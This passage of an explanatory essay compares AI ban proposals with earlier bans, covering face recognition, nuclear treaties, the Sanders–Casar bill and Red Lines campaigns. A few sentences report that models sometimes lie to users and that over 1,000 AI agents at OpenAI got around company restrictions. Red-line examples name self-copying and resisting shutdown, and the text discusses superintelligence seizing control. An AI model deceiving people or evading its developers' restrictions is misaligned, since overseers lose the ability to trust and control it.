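A few states also acted, usually more cautiously. In 2020 Vermont barred its police from using face recognition until the legislature authorised it, and in 2021 Maine banned most government use, with exceptions for serious crimes. In Massachusetts, where Boston, Cambridge and several other cities had bans, legislators passed a near-total ban on government use in 2020. The governor refused to sign it, and the state instead adopted a rule that generally lets police run searches with a court order.

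Lawmakers soon loosened some of the limits and let another expire. New Orleans banned police face recognition in December 2020 and allowed it again for violent crimes in July 2022. Virginia effectively banned local police from using face recognition in 2021, then permitted it under conditions a year later. California's three-year moratorium on face recognition in police body cameras lapsed at the start of 2023 because legislators did not extend it.

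Public opinion about the police explains lawmakers' change of direction between 2020 and 2022 better than San Francisco's example, which was available throughout and so cannot account for the change. Many of the bans followed the protests over the murder of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer in May 2020. Large technology companies also stopped selling face recognition to the police around that time, which ARTICLE 19 attributes to pressure from the public, investors and employees. By 2022 many cities were more worried about violent crime.

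The number of bans is also a poor measure of their effect. Boston's police were not using face recognition when the city banned it, so they gave up little. In cities that exempted criminal investigations, police kept the use they cared about most. ARTICLE 19 warns that exemptions "can swallow any rule". The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had evaded their cities' bans by asking other police forces to run searches for them.

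Bans spread to some related technologies. Oakland, California, banned face recognition in 2019 and, in early 2021, predictive policing software, which forecasts where crimes will happen or who will commit them. Campaigners' demands spread further than the laws did. According to ARTICLE 19, campaigners moved on from face recognition to other biometric technologies, and a few called for bans on large language models, though those efforts were much less developed.

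### Why some bans are easier to add

Oakland and the EU each added a ban on another technology or practice to an existing law. Oakland's council amended its ordinance on surveillance equipment, and EU lawmakers amended Article 5. Neither had to create a new system of rules or persuade anyone that a government may ban such things. Otherwise, bans mostly spread from one government to another, usually covering the same technology.

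Schwab and colleagues suggest that AI bans are most common where an older law already forbids the conduct, defines who must comply and provides a way to enforce it, because a government can then cover the AI version with an amendment. The laws on child abuse images in Britain and the EU fit this explanation, as do Brazil's rules on synthetic election campaign material. In such cases the older law is the important precedent, and an earlier ban on some other AI practice may add very little.

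An early AI ban can still make later rules more effective. In 2023 the Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own data protection law, banned certain commercial uses of AI systems unless they met set conditions. Three years later it created a scheme for outside bodies to certify that systems met those conditions. This gives modest support to the idea that a first ban leaves useful institutions behind, although the scheme came later and serves the same ban rather than a new one.

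Limits on dangerous capabilities lack this kind of head start, because no older law sets out how to decide whether an AI model is too good at finding security flaws, or who should test it before release. The EU's new rule for image generators comes closest, since it takes into account what a system can readily produce as well as what its maker intended. Lawmakers could apply the same test to a model that gives usable instructions for making a pathogen. But such a rule would allow the model to be sold once it had adequate safeguards, and it would not forbid anyone to build it.

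## How do proposals to ban superintelligence draw on earlier bans?

Some campaigners and lawmakers want to ban anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. No older law describes such a system, so they have looked for precedents, mostly in treaties on nuclear and other weapons.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The shortest proposal is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that it can be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did Steve Bannon, a former White House adviser to President Trump. Tens of thousands of people had signed by late 2025, according to *An International Agreement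 to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

The Statement therefore describes a moratorium, but it doesn't specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus or what developers would have to stop doing. That vagueness probably helped it attract people who agree on little else, but no government could enforce the Statement as written.

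### A treaty draft with precedents attached

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has warned for years that superintelligence could kill everyone. Their draft treaty of November 2025 is meant to turn the Statement's demand into rules. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and either country could veto decisions by the coalition's technical body.

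Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips. The draft would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). A run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. The technical body could make exceptions for work it considered safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

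To enforce these limits, inspectors must know where the chips are. Within 120 days, members would have to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to registered sites. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations, so someone cheating with the largest group allowed to stay unregistered would need about two years to reach the banned size.

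Scher and colleagues attach precedents to the articles of their draft. These are some of the main ones, with a weakness in each comparison:

| What the treaty would do | Precedent | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid everyone to build superintelligence | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | It let five states keep nuclear weapons |
| Stop a technology before it exists | Protocol on blinding lasers, 1995 | It forbids use and transfer, but not development |
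| Cap the size of training runs | Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons | Better methods let developers get more out of a run of the same size |
| Set the cap below what developers already do | Washington Naval Treaty, 1922, under which navies scrapped dozens of large warships | Governments owned the warships |
| Register and inspect chips | START I, 1991, on nuclear arsenals, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | An inspector cannot easily tell what a chip is calculating |
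| Make private companies comply | US laws that carried out the chemical treaty and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | Companies could replace many of the ozone-destroying gases |

Scher and colleagues acknowledge some of these weaknesses. They note that the laser protocol is not meant to stop anyone from testing such a weapon or making one by accident, whereas their treaty must prevent accidents too. They also write that precedent "demonstrates that the plan can be effectuated, not that it will be effective". Even this overstates the case, because each precedent shows only that governments once accepted a similar measure for a different technology, and no treaty has combined all these measures.

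### How well the nuclear comparison holds up

The draft relies most on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the model for its preamble, main promise and executive council. The comparison works best for scarce inputs. Nobody can build a nuclear bomb without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either takes large plants that are hard to hide. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. Advanced AI similarly takes thousands of specialised chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC leads in making them. Taiwan's awkward legal position also has a precedent, since Taiwan does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA.

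Inspection also carries over from earlier bans, at least in part. The draft bans large training runs whatever their purpose, so counting chips could help enforce it, though chip counts would do little to enforce a ban on particular purposes.

A limit on computing does not stay useful for long, though. Physics sets a minimum amount of plutonium for a bomb, but the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability has been falling to about a third of its previous level every year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and a developer could train it without telling anyone. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research into better training methods as well as the use of chips. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in contrast, protects members' right to do nuclear research for peaceful purposes,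 which made it easier for countries without the bomb to join.

The nuclear treaty also required much less of the leading powers. They kept their weapons and promised only to negotiate about disarmament. An AI treaty would immediately stop the most advanced work in the United States and China, the two countries whose agreement matters most. START I is a closer precedent, because it required Washington and Moscow each to give up more than 4,000 warheads. But both kept thousands more and could still deter each other, whereas a superintelligence treaty would require the United States and China to forgo superintelligence entirely.

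People generally consider the Non-Proliferation Treaty a success, even though India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining it and North Korea built them after leaving. Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange, so a treaty on superintelligence would have to prevent every such failure. If the chance that somebody evades the treaty were 2% a year, the chance of at least one evasion over 30 years would be about 45%. To lower this risk, their draft treaty would deny chips to countries that stay out and allow members to disrupt those countries' projects, which goes well beyond anything in the nuclear treaty.

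The most serious difference is that companies already sell AI to the public. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more computing than the draft would allow, and anyone can download some of them. Unlike a nuclear weapon, a downloaded model can be copied and shared online, and nobody can recall the copies. The draft would therefore let people keep using these models but would limit further training to 10²³ operations.

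By Scher and colleagues' reasoning, the plan also gets harder to carry out with each new generation of models. They wanted governments to stop before anyone had trained AI that could substantially automate AI research, because after that, inspectors would have to police what people do with existing models as well as the training of new ones. That point may be close. According to the libertarian magazine Reason, the evaluator METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

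The draft is an odd fit for the opening wedge argument, since Scher and colleagues do not want their ban to spread. They write that bans "are not usually the best way" to deal with dangerous technologies and that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they consider superintelligence an exception. Their approach resembles policy sequencing more than an early ban, because they hope milder measures will build momentum toward the treaty. They see no political will for the full treaty yet, so they suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building, as arms control has often done.

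### The Sanders and Casar bill

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September.

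The Sanders bill would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill has two definitions of superintelligence, one covering a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks and the other covering a system that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

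The first definition seems to have become narrower during September. In its original summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defined superintelligence to include systems that merely "match" people across "a broad range" of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. On the day they published the summary, OpenAI released its Astra model, which the company's president said might be powerful enough to count as AGI. If he was right, Astra arguably met the sponsors' definition of superintelligence.

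The bill would also pause work on any AI system trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. The EU's AI Act uses the same figure to identify general-purpose models that may pose risks serious enough to call for extra duties. The American bill's limit is ten times the one in the treaty draft. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, would exceed the treaty's limit but not the bill's.

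The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit their plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains.

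This pause is a moratorium, but its end depends on hiring and rule-making, whereas the Statement's prohibition would not end before scientists agree that superintelligence is safe. An administration could shorten the pause by staffing the department quickly and writing weak rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty. The separate ban on superintelligence would remain either way.

Sanders and Casar draw on nuclear law mainly for their proposal's penalties. People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution. The nuclear comparison is a form of grafting, because it ties AI to something that almost nobody thinks a private company should build. The cases differ, though, because no American company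 was selling nuclear weapons to the public when Congress outlawed private ones.

The sponsors also appeal to the companies' own promises. A press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, quotes commitments by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay development if they could not make their systems safe. Companies that have made such promises will find it harder to call a compulsory halt absurd. But they promised to stop only until they had adequate safeguards, which is much less than a permanent ban.

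Some employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, but says the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Trump told the UN in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and described superintelligence as a race that America was winning. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which shares some of the sponsors' fears, declined to endorse the bill and called for "a more measured approach".

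Casar acknowledged another objection, that the United States should not stop until other countries agree to. The bill directs the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements, but the domestic pause would not depend on them. If China did not stop, the pause would test whether a national ban can work as a precedent while the country's main rival ignores it.

### Does the bill already ban AI in use?

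In November, Reason objected that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. The objection concerns a separate ban on systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which the bill defines as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such traits and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them.

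The first trait is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Sanders and Casar said in a press release introducing the bill that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". They also said these models can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another trait on the list. Reason argues that, by the sponsors' own account, the leading AI companies are already building what the bill would outlaw.

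The bill's wording leaves some room to dispute the first example. A judge could read "automate the process" as covering only AI that does all of the research, and people still direct much of that work. The alternative wording, "greatly accelerate", is harder to dispute. If METR is right about Anthropic, the company's AI has helped to double the pace of progress, and a prosecutor could reasonably argue that this meets the definition.

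But Reason's objection does not depend on the first example, because one trait is enough. Roll Call reports that the list also includes the capacity to deceive humans. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that current models sometimes lie to their users despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. The sponsors' press release of 3 September says that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got around the company's restrictions. The objection is correct unless a court reads the traits very narrowly.

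The ban on possession makes the problem worse. Read literally, it would apply to somebody who had downloaded a free model capable of deception, even if they used it only to translate letters. The criminal penalties also cover reckless violations. Recklessness usually means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, so a developer who knew that its models sometimes lied might be considered reckless.

Sanders and Casar could answer that the bill is meant to cover today's most advanced systems, since they believe companies are already losing control of them. They could add that companies would get a chance to repair a system, because their summary says the new department would supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities". Casar has also said that the bill would not pause all AI, and that he is excited about possible medical breakthroughs. These answers explain what the sponsors want, but the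 clause that Reason quotes bans far more. Covering existing systems would also make the ban a late one, because companies and customers would be ready to defend what they already have.

An amendment could meet most of the objection by using the traits to decide where inspectors should go, as the chemical treaty uses quantities of phosgene, instead of making each trait a crime. The sponsors' own section-by-section summary comes close to this because, according to Stan, it treats a system's ability to modify itself as a warning sign.

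In an interview released on 11 November, Casar proposed a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, and thought that some Republicans might support it. When asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the September bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. The September bill is therefore already serving as a template, although Congress has not passed it, and a short bill that copied its list of traits would have the same flaw.

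### The British bill

*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in September that British lawmakers have their own bill to ban superintelligent AI. Its supporters appeal more to sovereignty than to weapons treaties. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes one who told colleagues that superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", able to seize control of infrastructure. He said the country needed to "take back control", the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union.

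A British ban on developing superintelligence would matter more than a ban in most other countries, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But the company could move the work to California, and a superintelligence built there could harm British people just as badly. For the bill to protect them, other countries would need to pass similar bans. ControlAI, a campaign group, says it is working on such bans with legislators elsewhere.

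If other parliaments copied a British ban, it would spread the way face recognition bans spread between American cities, with one government after another banning the same technology. The opening wedge argument also requires a ban to help with other technologies, but ControlAI's strategy does not depend on that. People who fear superintelligence as much as the bill's supporters do have little reason to care whether the ban helps with anything else.

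### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Another campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asks for several limits instead of one. It launched in September 2025, as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, with signatures from more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations. The signatories included ten Nobel laureates, former heads of state, and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms".

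The Call left the choice of red lines to governments, but its organisers offered examples. Some forbid uses, such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance, or passing it off as a human. Others concern what a system can do, such as copying itself without permission or resisting shutdown. Several have obvious precedents. A rule against AI helping people make nerve agents, for instance, would extend a prohibition most governments already accept.

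Less than a month before the deadline, governments had not reached the agreement. The EU's bans do not count towards it, since they apply only in the EU and the first eight were in force before the Call appeared. The UN talks on autonomous weapons, one of the areas on the organisers' list, had ended in November with a plan for more meetings.

On some points, governments were moving in the opposite direction from proposals to ban superintelligence. All members of the G20, a group of large economies, endorsed the Carolina Principles on 1 and 2 September 2026. Forkast reports that the principles advise against creating new regulators for AI and recommend applying each sector's existing rules. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, argued that governments "should not treat every emerging technology as a first-of-a-kind policy problem". Like supporters of a ban, Kratsios appealed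 to precedent, but he used it to argue for relying on existing rules.

A missed deadline should do less damage than a lost vote, because no government has formally rejected the idea. But the missed deadline shows how little many famous signatories can achieve when the leading AI power opposes international control.

Campaigners choosing between several narrow lines and one broad ban are partly trading a better chance of winning something against a better chance of preventing the worst outcome. Suppose they propose six narrow lines, each with an independent 30% chance of being adopted. They have an 88% chance of winning at least one, but less than a 0.1% chance of winning all six. If the opening wedge argument is right, the chances are not independent, because winning the first line will raise the odds of winning the rest.

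Narrow lines are also easier to explain to someone who wants to keep using AI. A company can stop its model from designing pathogens and still sell it to accountants. If one line is badly drawn, a government can change it without changing the others. But each line covers only a danger that somebody has already thought of. Supporters of a broad ban fear that a superintelligence would find ways to do harm that nobody had listed, so they would rather stop developers from building it. A broad ban, however, depends on a single definition, which can easily cover ordinary products, as Reason objected.

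The two approaches need not compete, because someone can want a ban on superintelligence and still support rules on nuclear launch. Hinton and Bengio signed both the Call and the Statement. But lawmakers who adopted a few narrow red lines might feel they had dealt with AI, like the people in the nudge experiments who lost interest in a carbon tax. That risk is greatest for lines that companies would easily accept, such as a ban on letting chatbots launch missiles.

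### Conditions instead of a pause

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, rejects a general pause but wants the law to slow the most advanced work. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes legislation requiring the leading AI companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their laboratories. The government could block a training run it considered too risky. A company that had built a much stronger model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one.

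Amodei's proposal is mostly a safety standard that includes a short moratorium. Sanders and Casar would make it a crime to possess AI that greatly accelerates AI research, whereas Amodei would let companies use such AI after a delay. If each generation of models took six months to build, adding 90 days to each would cut the number built in two years from four to fewer than three. Evaluators would have more time to find problems, but the AI would continue to improve.

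This approach avoids the problem of defining superintelligence in advance, because officials would judge each model on its test results. It depends on the quality of those tests and on officials' willingness to act on them. Anthropic, which proposed the approach, also has a financial interest in it, because the company sells advanced AI and would lose far more from a ban than from a three-month wait. Even conditional limits would be difficult to win, since Trump has resisted calls from Amodei and other technology leaders for more oversight, according to Fortune.

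Supporters of a ban could still treat Amodei's plan as a first step, even though it bans very little. An agency that can block one training run already has much of the staff, access and legal authority it would need to block all large ones. Amodei's opposition to a general pause suggests that Anthropic would help them create the agency but oppose using it to block all large training runs.
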